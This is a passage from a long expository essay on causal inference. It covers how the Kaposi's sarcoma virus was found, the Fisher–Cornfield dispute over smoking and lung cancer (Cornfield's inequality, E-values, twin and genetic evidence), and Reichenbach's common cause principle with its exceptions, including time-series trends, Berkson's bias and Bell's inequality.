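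The method that found the virus was also independent of the AIDS records, so an error in one kind of evidence was unlikely to appear in the other. The comparison of tumour and skin used no information about sex, geography or transfusions, and could have turned up a common bacterium or nothing at all. If the records had shown a false pattern, for example because doctors misclassified patients, that would not have put the same foreign DNA into nearly every tumour. Laboratory contamination would not have produced the pattern of antibodies across the population.

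Later surveys have also broadly confirmed the geography. *Primary nasopharyngeal Kaposi's sarcoma without cutaneous manifestations* gives infection rates of 69–90% in Uganda, 10–30% in Mediterranean countries and below 6% in the United States. *Model Systems of Gammaherpesvirus Infection, Immunity, and Disease* puts the rate among men who have sex with men at 25–60%. Estimates vary, and *Head and Neck Kaposi Sarcoma* reports only 38.7% for Uganda, but that is still more than six times the American rate.

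### What could have been wrong

The records were stronger evidence that a second cause existed than they were for any detail about it. Several agents could have produced the same pattern, for example one in Africa and another among gay men in New York. Beral and colleagues argued that the agent must be the same with or without HIV, citing the HIV-negative men in New York and the similar rates of the cancer in AIDS patients living in Africa and in those born in Africa, the Caribbean or Central America. Neither observation rules out several agents. The tumours look the same under the microscope in every group, which made a single agent a reasonable guess, but only the DNA tests could confirm it.

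They were partly wrong about how the agent spreads. They expected mainly sexual transmission, and argued against spread through faeces because few young children had the disease. That was weak evidence, because an infection that is rare in American homes will seldom reach children there by any route. Infected people shed the most virus in their saliva, and in parts of Africa children often catch it from parents or siblings. *Recent Studies on Kaposi's Sarcoma-Associated Herpesvirus Circular RNAs* calls saliva the most common route. Sexual contact remains important among gay men in Western countries, although the exact routes are still uncertain.

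Studies of individual behaviour did not resolve this. *Kaposi's sarcoma in a cohort of homosexual and bisexual men* (1990) found that AIDS patients with and without the cancer did not differ significantly in their use of nitrites (poppers), their number of partners or certain sexual practices. Later interviews with 65 men with AIDS linked the cancer to oral-anal contact and found that poppers were unrelated to it once this contact was taken into account, which is further evidence against poppers. The link also suggested spread through faeces, but saliva now seems a better explanation, since the same contact involves both.

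Beral and colleagues were closer to the truth about blood. They guessed that the agent might be attached to cells. That would explain why transfusions carried more risk than clotting factors, which contain almost no cells. The virus does live in white blood cells and can spread through transfusions, though the low rate of Kaposi's sarcoma among recipients suggests that it spread this way much less readily than HIV did.

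The cancer's link to sex between men appears to have been new in the early 1980s. *Kaposi's sarcoma in England and Wales before the AIDS epidemic* found nearly equal numbers of male and female patients in the earlier records. Among men who later died, none of those diagnosed between 1971 and 1980 was single, compared with 40% of those diagnosed between 1981 and 1985. Marital status is a poor guide to sexuality, but the change was large. An epidemiologist with only the earlier records would have had little reason to suspect a sexually transmitted virus.

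## Smoking and lung cancer: testing a proposed hidden cause

In the 1950s, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher challenged the claim that smoking causes lung cancer by suggesting that some people's genes might both incline them to smoke and give them cancer. Nobody could observe such genes at the time, but Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues calculated how common they would have to be among smokers to explain the correlation. Later studies of twins and individual genes showed that genes do influence smoking, as Fisher suggested, but that this influence can't explain why smokers get lung cancer.

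### The early evidence

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Doll and Hill (1950) looked for a cause in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, a case-control study, which compares the past of people who have a disease with that of people who don't. They compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had diseases other than cancer. They defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year.

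Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. The odds of having smoked were therefore about 14 times as high among the cancer patients, although this estimate is rough because so few of them had never smoked. Among the men who smoked, 26.0% of those with lung cancer had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others.

The interviewers usually knew who had lung cancer, so they might have questioned those patients more closely. Doll and Hill checked this using 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have the disease. These patients' smoking habits resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' expectations had not produced the result.

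Cohort studies avoid this problem because they record people's habits first and then wait to see who falls ill. Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire to British doctors and assembled a cohort of 40,701, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 men for 44 months. Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* gives the men's lung cancer death rates as 104 per 100,000 a year among cigarette smokers and 10 among non-smokers. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* puts the summary ratio of smokers' to non-smokers' death rates from lung cancer at 10.8 across the seven cohorts available in 1964, with a range from 4.9 to 20.2.

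The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson suspected a selection effect, in which the non-smokers who joined such studies were unusually healthy. According to *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009), Cornfield's group replied that the gap between smokers and non-smokers should then have narrowed as the studies went on, but for lung cancer it widened.

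### Fisher's case for a hidden genotype

In 1950, Doll and Hill had considered whether smoking and lung cancer had a common cause, but could not think of one. Fisher, who had done much to develop the randomised experiment, thought this was no reason to rule one out. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (Fisher, 1958), he explained that if researchers decided by lot who smokes, neither early cancer nor a hidden factor could produce the correlation by influencing who smokes. But nobody could order a thousand teenagers to smoke 30 cigarettes a day, so both possibilities remained open. Fisher suggested that the inflammation that precedes lung cancer might lead people to seek comfort in cigarettes, but he thought a common cause was more likely. The obvious candidate was the genotype, a person's genetic make-up. Strains of laboratory mice almost always differ in how often they get cancer, and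 people's temperaments presumably affect whether they take up smoking.

In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), Fisher supported the link between genes and smoking with data on male twins from Germany. Only 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (52%). A critic objected that identical twins might imitate each other more than fraternal twins do. Fisher answered in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with English data, mostly on female twins, that included identical pairs separated at or soon after birth. Similar habits were about as common among the separated pairs (23 of 27) as among identical pairs who grew up together (21 of 26), which imitation could hardly explain. However, the twin data did not cover cancer, so they could not show that genes also influence who develops it.

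Supporters of the causal explanation also pointed out that heavy smokers get lung cancer more often than light smokers, and that people who quit get it less often than people who continue. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), Fisher denied that these facts were independent evidence. If the same genes make people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, people with a strong form of the genotype might smoke heavily and often get cancer, while those with a weak form might smoke little or quit easily. He was right that a common cause can produce such a gradient.

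Fisher also emphasized the data on inhaling. If smoke in the lungs causes cancer, inhalers should get it more often. But among Doll and Hill's smokers, 61.6% of the cancer patients said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the others. Doll and Hill called the result anomalous and noted that the difference disappeared when they compared the cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed. Fisher obtained the original counts and compared men who had smoked similar amounts. In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), he mocked the researchers for not announcing that inhaling prevents cancer. In the counts he printed, 398 inhalers had lung cancer, and about 457 would have had it if inhalers had it as often as non-inhalers. Fisher gave the expected number as 445, apparently because of arithmetic errors.

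This was a problem for a simple version of the causal theory, but it hardly supported the genotype hypothesis, which could have fitted any result. People may also misreport how they inhale, and how deeply they inhale affects where in the airways the smoke settles. Hammond's later study of a million Americans found that deeper inhalers had higher death rates from lung cancer.

Fisher's remaining objection was that lung cancer was increasing faster in men, even though smoking had increased more among women. Doll and Hill had already noted in 1950 that most women old enough to get the cancer had never smoked or had only recently begun. Because lung cancer takes decades to develop, we would expect it to increase later in women.

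### Same forecasts, different advice

A life insurer could set the right premium without knowing whether smoking caused lung cancer or a hidden cause led to both, because smokers were about ten times as likely as non-smokers to die of the disease either way.

Whether to advise smokers to quit depends on whether quitting would lower their risk of lung cancer. If Fisher was right, a smoker who quit would keep the same genes and the same risk. An insurer that offered a discount for quitting would then attract customers whose risk had not changed.

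Fisher accepted that a smoker might reasonably quit "as a kind of insurance" against a danger nobody could yet assess, but he opposed a public campaign that might frighten millions of people for nothing. Yet his reasoning about the individual can also support a public warning. Suppose that quitting lowers a smoker's risk of dying of lung cancer by 10 percentage points if smoking is the cause, and has no effect on it if genes are. A smoker who sees only a one-in-four chance that smoking is the cause should still expect quitting to lower the risk by 2.5 points. A warning could have stated the uncertainty and left smokers to decide.

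### How common the factor would have to be

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, asked how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to smoking to explain the whole correlation. Suppose that smoking has no effect. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the factor and p₀ the smaller share of non-smokers who have it. People with the factor have a risk a of lung cancer, and people without it have a lower risk b. The risks for smokers and non-smokers are then

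R₁ = p₁a + (1 − p₁)b

R₀ = p₀a + (1 − p₀)b

If we multiply the first equation by p₀ and the second by p₁ and subtract, the terms containing a cancel:

p₀R₁ − p₁R₀ = −(p₁ − p₀)b

The right-hand side can't be positive, so p₀R₁ is at most p₁R₀, and therefore

R₁/R₀ ≤ p₁/p₀

If a hidden factor explains the whole association between smoking and lung cancer, the ratio of its prevalence in smokers to its prevalence in non-smokers must be at least as large as the risk ratio. If smokers have nine times the risk, the factor must be at least nine times as common among them, for example 90% against 10%. At most a ninth of non-smokers can have it, since no more than 100% of smokers can.

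Even 90% against 10% is enough only if b is zero, which means that nobody without the factor ever gets lung cancer. If people with the factor had 20 times the risk of people without it, the ratio between smokers and non-smokers would be

(0.9 × 20 + 0.1) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9) ≈ 6.2

The inequality also weakens Fisher's reply about heavy smokers. A genotype could produce some increase in risk with heavier smoking, but the actual increase was steep. Zwahlen gives the relative risk for heavy smokers as about 60. To explain this risk, the genotype would have to be at least 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers, so no more than 1.7% of non-smokers could have it.

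Cornfield and colleagues argued that nobody had found or even suggested such a factor. Abraham Lilienfeld, a co-author, had looked for psychological differences between smokers and non-smokers. In the strongest difference he found, 18 of 903 smokers said they very often felt like smashing things for no good reason, compared with 7 of 903 non-smokers. The feeling was 2.6 times as common among smokers, so it couldn't account for a risk ratio above 2.6.

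Poole argues that the group should also have looked at differences in risk. Subtracting the two original equations gives

R₁ − R₀ = (p₁ − p₀)(a − b)

Since a − b can't exceed 1, the difference in risk can't exceed the difference in prevalence. Bad temper passes the ratio test for coronary artery disease, because smokers' death rate was only 1.7 times that of non-smokers, but it fails this one. Hammond and Horn's rates imply that about 3.2% of smokers and 1.9% of non-smokers died of the disease in 44 months, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The prevalence of bad temper differed by only 1.2 points, so it couldn't explain the whole difference in deaths even if every bad-tempered man had died of the disease in those 44 months and nobody else had.

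Poole conjectures that overlooking this second test delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease. Berkson had objected that the cohort studies linked smoking to an implausible number of diseases, but smoking turned out to cause many of them. In Hammond and Horn's data, smokers had 363 excess coronary deaths per 100,000 a year, nearly four times their excess of lung cancer deaths.

### From Cornfield's inequality to the E-value

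Cornfield's inequality limits one link, between the factor and smoking, and lets the factor's effect on cancer be as large as anyone likes. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, limit both links together. Let A be how many times as common the factor is among smokers as among non-smokers, and B how many times it multiplies the risk of cancer. If smoking has no effect, the largest risk ratio the factor can produce is

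AB / (A + B − 1)

The E-value is the strength that both links would need if they were equally strong. For a risk ratio of 9, we replace A and B with E and solve

E² / (2E − 1) = 9

which gives E = 9 + √72, or about 17.5. For any risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The number is nearly twice Cornfield's because his 9 is only the least that the factor's link with smoking must reach, however strong its link with lung cancer is. A factor nine times as common among smokers that also multiplied the risk by nine would meet Cornfield's condition, but could produce a ratio of at most 81/17, or about 4.8. The table shows other combinations that could just reach 9.

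| Times as common among smokers | Times it must multiply the risk of cancer |
|---|---|
| 9 | No finite number is enough |
| 10 | 81 |
| 12 | 33 |
| 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 33 | 12 |

These are minimum requirements. A yes-or-no factor that was 17.5 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and that multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 17.5, would produce a ninefold risk only if every smoker and 5.7% of non-smokers had it. If half of smokers had it and it was still 17.5 times as common among them, it would have to multiply the risk by 34.

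Ding and VanderWeele's bound covers a combination of many genes as well as a single yes-or-no factor. For a combination, A and B are the largest ratios between the groups and between levels of the combined factor. For the risk ratio of 10.73 in Hammond and Horn's study, they calculate that both links would have to reach 20.95. Using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 8.02, they get 15.52.

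E-values are easy to overinterpret because the formula uses only the risk ratio. Two studies with the same risk ratio get the same E-value even if one adjusted for every known confounder and the other adjusted for none. The E-value also doesn't account for other errors, such as a badly chosen sample or false answers about smoking. Leppälä (2023) notes in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* that odds ratios need their own bounds, though odds ratios are close to risk ratios for a disease as rare as lung cancer.

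The most important criticism is that a threshold doesn't show how likely a real confounder is to exceed it. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) therefore calls such methods descriptive and proposes calculating the probability that confounding exceeds the threshold. People want to know this probability, but calculating it requires a judgement, based on knowledge of the subject, about how strong hidden confounders tend to be. For smoking, that knowledge comes partly from studies of how much genes affect smoking and lung cancer.

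### Twins who differ in smoking

If Fisher was right, the genotype screens off smoking from lung cancer, so among people with the same genotype, smokers should get the disease no more often than non-smokers. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, so researchers can check this by comparing them, without knowing which genes are involved. Some researchers proposed this test in the 1950s, but it requires many pairs in which only one twin smokes, and decades of waiting.

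Researchers in the Nordic countries eventually had data on 115,407 twins whose smoking habits were recorded before any cancer diagnosis. Among identical pairs in which only one twin had ever smoked, the smoker's rate of lung cancer was 5.4 times the other twin's, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 14.0. Under Fisher's hypothesis, the ratio would be 1. In fraternal pairs the ratio was 5.0. If shared genes explained much of the correlation, the ratio should have been clearly lower in identical pairs than in fraternal ones.

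The interval is wide because few such pairs included a case of lung cancer. The test also can't rule out a hidden factor that identical twins don't share, such as a dangerous job. But such a factor would have to be at least five times as common among the smoking twins as among the nonsmoking twins to explain the estimate, by Cornfield's inequality. The ratio is lower than in the early cohorts, perhaps partly because people who had stopped smoking still counted as smokers.

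### What happens when people stop

Richard Peto and colleagues estimated in 2000 that 16% of British men who continued to smoke cigarettes would die of lung cancer by the age of 75, if nothing else killed them first. The figure was 10% for men who stopped at about 60, 6% for those who stopped at 50, 3% at 40, and 2% at 30.

Fisher could have replied that people who stop early have different genes from those who stop late or never. The same genes would then have to determine both when people quit and their risk of cancer, with earlier quitters at lower risk. That is possible, but it is an extra assumption with no independent evidence, while the causal account predicts that risk depends on how long people smoke.

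Researchers can't assign people to smoke, but they can randomly offer some smokers help with stopping. In a trial that Nicholas Anthonisen and colleagues reported in 2005, 5,887 smokers with early lung disease received either an intensive programme or ordinary care. After five years, 22% of the programme group had stopped for good, compared with 5% of the ordinary-care group. Over about 14 years, the annual death rate was 8.8 per 1,000 in the programme group and 10.4 in the ordinary-care group. Genes can't explain this difference, because the researchers assigned the help at random. These rates cover deaths from all causes, and the trial was too small to show clearly whether the programme reduced deaths from lung cancer alone.

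### The genes that Fisher predicted

Fisher was right that genes influence smoking. *Genetic Influences on Smoking Behavior and Nicotine Dependence* reports that in twin studies, genetic differences accounted for an average of 53% of the variation in cigarette smoking. Estimates from individual studies ranged from 28% to 84%.

In 2008, researchers who scanned the whole genome found variants associated with both smoking and lung cancer. They lie in a region of chromosome 15 that contains genes for nicotine receptors, the molecules through which nicotine acts on nerve cells. According to *Bridging the clinical gaps*, a later analysis of 38,617 smokers linked one of these variants to heavier smoking, with an odds ratio of 1.33. Fisher had proposed this kind of gene, but the variant's link to smoking is far too weak to explain the association between smoking and lung cancer. An odds ratio above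 1 is larger than the corresponding ratio of prevalences, so by Cornfield's inequality the variant alone can't explain a risk ratio above 1.33 between heavier and lighter smokers.

The variant could also affect cancer by making people smoke more, in which case smoking would be a cause of the disease and not just correlated with it. People who have never smoked provide a test, since a variant that works only through smoking should not affect their risk. *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk* combined studies of never-smokers and found no significant link, although it had a better than 80% chance of detecting a relative risk as small as 1.1. However, *Association study of nicotinic acetylcholine receptor genes identifies a novel lung cancer susceptibility locus* found that one variant in the region was associated with lung cancer in African-Americans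 who had never smoked, with an odds ratio of 1.58 (interval 1.12 to 2.26). A small direct effect therefore remains possible, at least in some populations.

Estimates of how much of the effect runs through smoking depend heavily on how researchers measure smoking. Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of cigarettes people smoked accounted for only about 3% of the variants' association with lung cancer, or up to about 12% if people had reported their smoking very inaccurately. This is compatible with the result for never-smokers, because the same analysis found that the variants increased the risk more in people who smoked more. People with these variants may also draw more smoke from each cigarette, which a count of cigarettes would miss. In the same year, Marcus Munafò and colleagues measured smoke intake more accurately with cotinine, a substance the body makes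 from nicotine. The differences in cotinine were large enough to account for roughly the whole association. A crude measure of smoking can make a path through smoking look like a direct effect of the gene, just as a crude measure of air pressure would leave a correlation between the needle and the storm.

Other inherited risks are also modest. *Targeting lung cancer screening to individuals at greatest risk* reports that people with a parent, sibling or child who has had lung cancer have about 1.5 times the usual risk after adjustment for smoking. Relatives share only some of their genes, so this figure understates how much a single powerful genotype could raise the risk. *Association of smoking and polygenic risk with the incidence of lung cancer* provides a more direct comparison, because it scored people on many genetic variants at once and then recorded who developed the disease.

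Compared with never-smokers at low genetic risk, current smokers developed lung cancer at 11.3 times the rate if their genetic risk was low and 22.5 times the rate if it was high. High genetic risk therefore roughly doubled a smoker's risk, but never-smokers with high genetic risk had no significant excess. The genetic risk score includes only variants already identified, so it could be missing a powerful one. The comparison of identical twins covers that possibility because they share the unknown variants too.

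## Venetian sea levels, bread prices and entangled particles: correlations without a common cause

Spearman and Fisher each explained a correlation by proposing a common cause that nobody had observed. They relied on the general rule that if two things correlate and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated this rule in a 1956 book. It often holds, but it has exceptions. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain correlate because both have risen for centuries. Two unrelated diseases can correlate among hospital patients because of how people are admitted. Some pairs of particles give correlated results that no ordinary common cause could produce.

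### Two lamps and a fuse

Reichenbach wrote, "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." Hofer-Szabó quotes his example of two lamps in a room that suddenly go out in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*. The bulbs are unlikely to have burned out at the same moment by chance, so we look for a blown fuse or a power cut.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states the rule in terms of probabilities. Suppose that two events A and B happen together more often than they would if they were independent, and that neither causes the other. According to the principle, there is then an earlier event C that causes both and meets four conditions:

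P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)

P(A | C) > P(A | not C)

P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

Under the first two conditions, A and B are independent once we know whether C happened, so C screens them off from each other. Under the other two, C makes each of them more likely. Together the conditions guarantee a correlation, because they imply that

P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

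and every factor on the right is positive.

Suppose that the fuse blows on 1% of evenings and that each bulb burns out independently on 0.1% of the other evenings. Both lamps then go out on just over 1% of evenings, about 83 times as often as if they were independent. When both are out, there is a 99.99% probability that the fuse has blown.

A correlation can be evidence that a common cause exists without establishing that the cause acted in a particular case. In another of Reichenbach's examples, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre company usually eat at the same restaurants. On 10% of nights the food is bad, and each then falls ill with probability 0.8, compared with 0.1 on other nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. But when both are ill, the probability that the food was bad is only 0.88.

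### Meeting the conditions without being a cause

An event can meet all four conditions without causing either of the correlated events. Suppose the fuse box has a warning light that comes on the instant the fuse blows, just before the lamps fade. The warning light screens off the two lamps from each other just as the blown fuse does, but unscrewing the warning light would not keep either lamp lit.

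San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* cites a 1999 proof that any ordinary probability model with a finite set of correlations can be enlarged until every correlation has an event that meets the four conditions for a common cause. A defender of the common cause principle can therefore always propose a hidden event with the right probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no observation could refute the principle if it required only these four conditions of a common cause. A testable proposal has to add something to them, as Beral and colleagues did when they proposed that their hidden cause was an infection.

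A real common cause can also fail the conditions. If the two actors share a draughty dressing room as well as their meals, their illnesses will still correlate on nights when the food was good. In a more troubling example, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory where a chemical process works only 80% of the time, purely by chance, and produces both a useful chemical and a pollutant whenever it works. Starting the process is a common cause of the two. Once it starts, the probability of getting both is 0.8, but screening off would require 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. That is a good reply if the principle describes how the world happens to work, but a poor one if it is meant to be part of what "cause" means.

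The principle also applies only if A and B are separate events. A pupil's mark on the first question of a test correlates with the total mark because the total includes it, and no cause has to connect them.

Defenders of Reichenbach's principle sometimes appeal to a theorem that Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma published in 1991. Suppose that each variable in a system depends only on its direct causes and an error term, that no variable causes itself through a loop, and that the error terms are independent. Common causes then screen off their effects from one another, as Reichenbach expected. But people usually take the error terms to be independent because they have no causal connection, and that inference assumes nearly the whole principle. The case for the principle therefore rests mainly on its track record, so exceptions to it matter.

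### Rising seas and dearer bread

The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed the best-known exception. These are the figures he used to illustrate it, as San Pedro reproduces them:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Bread price in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.6 |

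The sea level and the price of bread are each above average in half of the years. If they were independent, both would be above average in a quarter of the years, but both are above average in half of them. The correlation coefficient is 0.99. According to Sober, the two quantities rise for separate reasons, so there is no common cause to find.

One reply is that the principle is about probabilities, and the table doesn't establish a correlation in that sense. We can estimate the share of black balls in an urn by drawing balls because each draw is independent of the last. The eight years are not independent, since a year with a high sea level is usually followed by another, so the share of years in which something happened is a poor estimate of any fixed probability. Comparing the changes from each year to the next removes much of the trend. The sea rises by 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and bread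 prices by 1, 1, 4, 4, 1, 4 and 1. The correlation between these changes is 0.47, which could easily be due to chance with only seven pairs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this reply. An actor who is ill on Monday will probably still be ill on Tuesday, so if we exclude every case in which one observation depends on the last, we may lose many of the examples that make the principle attractive. But the difficulty is less serious for the actors than for the sea. A researcher could study many theatre companies, or nights months apart, and would still find the correlation, but there is only one history of Venice and Britain to sample.

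In *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), Sober rejects the attempts to save the principle. He argues that the sample is not misleading, because figures from a longer period would show the same correlation. He also considers a weaker principle that would avoid the example, but rejects it using evolutionary biology, where two species may share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. San Pedro explains that Sober would instead compare how probable the correlation is with a common cause and without one. Two steadily rising quantities will correlate either way, so their correlation is hardly evidence for a common cause.

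San Pedro also describes a reply by Daniel Steel, who accepts that the correlation is genuine but attributes it to mixing different periods. Suppose the sea level and bread prices are each "high" in 10% of years in one century and 90% of years in a later one, and are independent within each century. Both are then high in 1% of the earlier years and 81% of the later ones. Over the two centuries together, each is high in half of the years, and both are high in 41%, compared with 25% if they were independent.

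"The year belongs to the later century" meets all four of Reichenbach's conditions here, as does "the year is later than average" in Sober's table. San Pedro admits that he can't make sense of a date as a cause. He concludes that a correlation that results only from pooling data over time needs no causal explanation, so Sober's example does not count against the principle. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with two replies, that the example is compatible with the principle and that it doesn't matter in practice, and proposes another version of the principle. The philosophers disagree about what the principle should cover, but none of their replies would justify using the table as evidence of a hidden influence on both Venetian sea levels and British bread prices.

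### Yule's playing cards

The statistician Udny Yule investigated such correlations long before Sober, in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). He compared the annual death rate from 1866 to 1911 with the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against getting such a high correlation by chance from 46 unrelated pairs of values were many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was nonsense, though he joked that an enthusiast could attribute both declines to the progress of science.

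He suspected the test was at fault, because it assumes that each year's value is independent of the last. Smooth waves violate this assumption. If one wave lags another by a quarter of a cycle, their correlation over a full cycle is zero. But a short stretch of either wave is almost a straight line, so over a short period the correlation is usually close to 1 or −1.

To test the idea, Yule made artificial series by repeatedly shuffling playing cards and drawing one, counting black cards as positive and red ones as negative. The simplest series was the draws themselves. Another was their running total, so each value was the last one plus a random change. For the smoothest series, he added up overlapping groups of eleven draws and took the running total of those sums, so a rise was usually followed by another rise. He made a second set of running totals by drawing numbered counters from a bag.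 He then calculated 600 correlations for each kind of series, using ten values at a time. The last column is calculated from his counts.

| Series | Correlations stronger than 0.8 in either direction |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.7% |
| Running totals (the set made with counters) | 12% |
| Running totals whose changes also persist | 58% |

Yule reused the same stretches of each series in many pairs, so the first and last figures are less certain than 600 correlations would normally make them, but the difference is still very large. The series came from separate random draws, so neither a causal link nor a common cause could have produced the strong correlations.

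Yule thought that such correlations would disappear if we could observe the two quantities for long enough. That is true of regular waves, but not of running totals of random changes. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, notes that for some series of this kind the calculated correlation doesn't seem to approach a fixed value as the record grows, even when the series are independent. A thousand years of data on two running totals can be as misleading as ten. Comparing the changes works better, because each change is drawn independently of the others. This wouldn't be enough for Yule's smoothest series, in which each change is correlated with the one before.

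### Two diseases in one hospital

Selection can also make unrelated things correlate. In 1946 Joseph Berkson showed that two diseases can correlate among hospital patients even if they are independent in the population. Suppose 10% of the people in a town have diabetes, 10% have gallstones, and neither disease makes the other more likely. Over a year the hospital admits 5% of people with neither disease, 20% of people with only one, and 36% of people with both. The 36% is what we would expect if each disease separately had a 20% chance of putting someone in hospital.

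| | People in the town | Admitted | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 36% | 36 |
| Diabetes only | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Gallstones only | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 5% | 405 |

In the town, 10% of people have gallstones whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, 36 of the 216 patients with diabetes have gallstones, or 17%, compared with 180 of the 585 other patients, or 31%. The rate is higher among patients without diabetes because they must be in the hospital for some other reason, and gallstones are a common one. A doctor who saw only these patients might wrongly think that diabetes protects people from gallstones.

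The direction of the correlation depends on the admission rates. In this example, either disease alone makes admission four times as likely. If having both made it sixteen times as likely, the hospital would admit 80% of people with both diseases, and the correlation would disappear. If the hospital admitted more than 80% of them, the correlation would be positive.

A defender of Reichenbach can correctly reply that the diseases are independent in the town, so there is no correlation to explain. But a researcher with only the hospital's records can't tell whether the diseases are correlated in the town. Doll and Hill's first study of smoking was open to this kind of error because all its subjects were hospital patients. The later cohort studies did not recruit people through hospitals.

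Statisticians call admission to the hospital a collider because it is a common effect of the two diseases. Holding a common cause fixed removes the correlation it produces, but adjusting for as many variables as possible can make an estimate worse, because holding a collider fixed can create a correlation.

Colliders also help identify causal structure. When two variables are independent but become correlated once we hold a third fixed, the only causal structure of the three variables that implies exactly this pattern is one in which the first two both cause the third. Screening off is less informative because it fits a chain in either direction as well as a common cause. This is why algorithms such as PC, which Nastl and Hardt tried on their prediction tasks, look for colliders. Reichenbach had hoped to derive the direction of causation from common causes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia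 of Philosophy, he would have done better with colliders.

### A limit on common causes

With trends and selection, a defender of the principle can deny that the correlation exists in the underlying probabilities. That defence doesn't work for entangled particles, whose joint quantum state can't be divided into a separate state for each particle. Suppose a source repeatedly sends one particle of an entangled pair to Alice and the other to Bob, in laboratories far apart. Each chooses one of two settings on a measuring device and gets a result of +1 or −1.

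A common cause can easily explain a perfect correlation at one pair of settings. If a factory posts one glove of every pair to Alice and the other to Bob, Alice can tell from her left glove that Bob has a right one, and the common cause is the packing of the gloves. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved a limit on the correlations that such common causes can produce when Alice and Bob can choose what to measure. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published the CHSH inequality, named after their initials, which is the version of this limit that experimenters use most often.

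Suppose that the common cause gives each pair of particles a set of instructions. Alice's particle will give the result A₁ at her first setting and A₂ at her second, and Bob's will give B₁ or B₂. Each of these is +1 or −1. Now consider the quantity

A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂)

If B₁ and B₂ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore always 2 or −2, whatever the instructions. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products for each pair of particles, but over many pairs they can estimate the average of each product. If E(A₁B₁) is the average of A₁B₁, and so on, the CHSH quantity is

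S = E(A₁B₁) + E(A₁B₂) + E(A₂B₁) − E(A₂B₂)

and it must lie between −2 and 2. The same limit holds if the common cause fixes only the probability of each result. We then replace A₁ and the others by their averages given the common cause, which lie between −1 and 1, and screening off allows us to multiply them as before.

Quantum theory predicts a larger value. For one entangled state, if Bob reverses the sign of all his results, the average product equals the cosine of the angle between the two devices. Let Alice's settings be 0° and 90°, and Bob's 45° and −45°. Three of the four combinations are then 45° apart and have an average product of 0.71. The fourth, Alice's 90° with Bob's −45°, is 135° apart and has an average product of −0.71. So

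S = 0.71 + 0.71 + 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 2.83

In 1980 Boris Tsirelson proved that this value, 2√2, is the largest that quantum theory allows. We can also describe the difference as a game in which Alice and Bob's results should match for three combinations of settings and differ for the fourth. If they choose settings at random, they can succeed at most 75% of the time using instructions from a common cause, but 85% of the time using entangled particles.

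### Experiments without loopholes

Experiments since the 1970s had found values of S above 2, but each left a loophole. If the laboratories were too close together, a signal at the speed of light could have carried the setting of one particle's device to the other's. If the detectors missed many particles, the results could have come from a selection effect like Berkson's. The chance of detecting a particle might depend on its instructions and on the setting, so S could exceed 2 among the detected pairs but not among all pairs.

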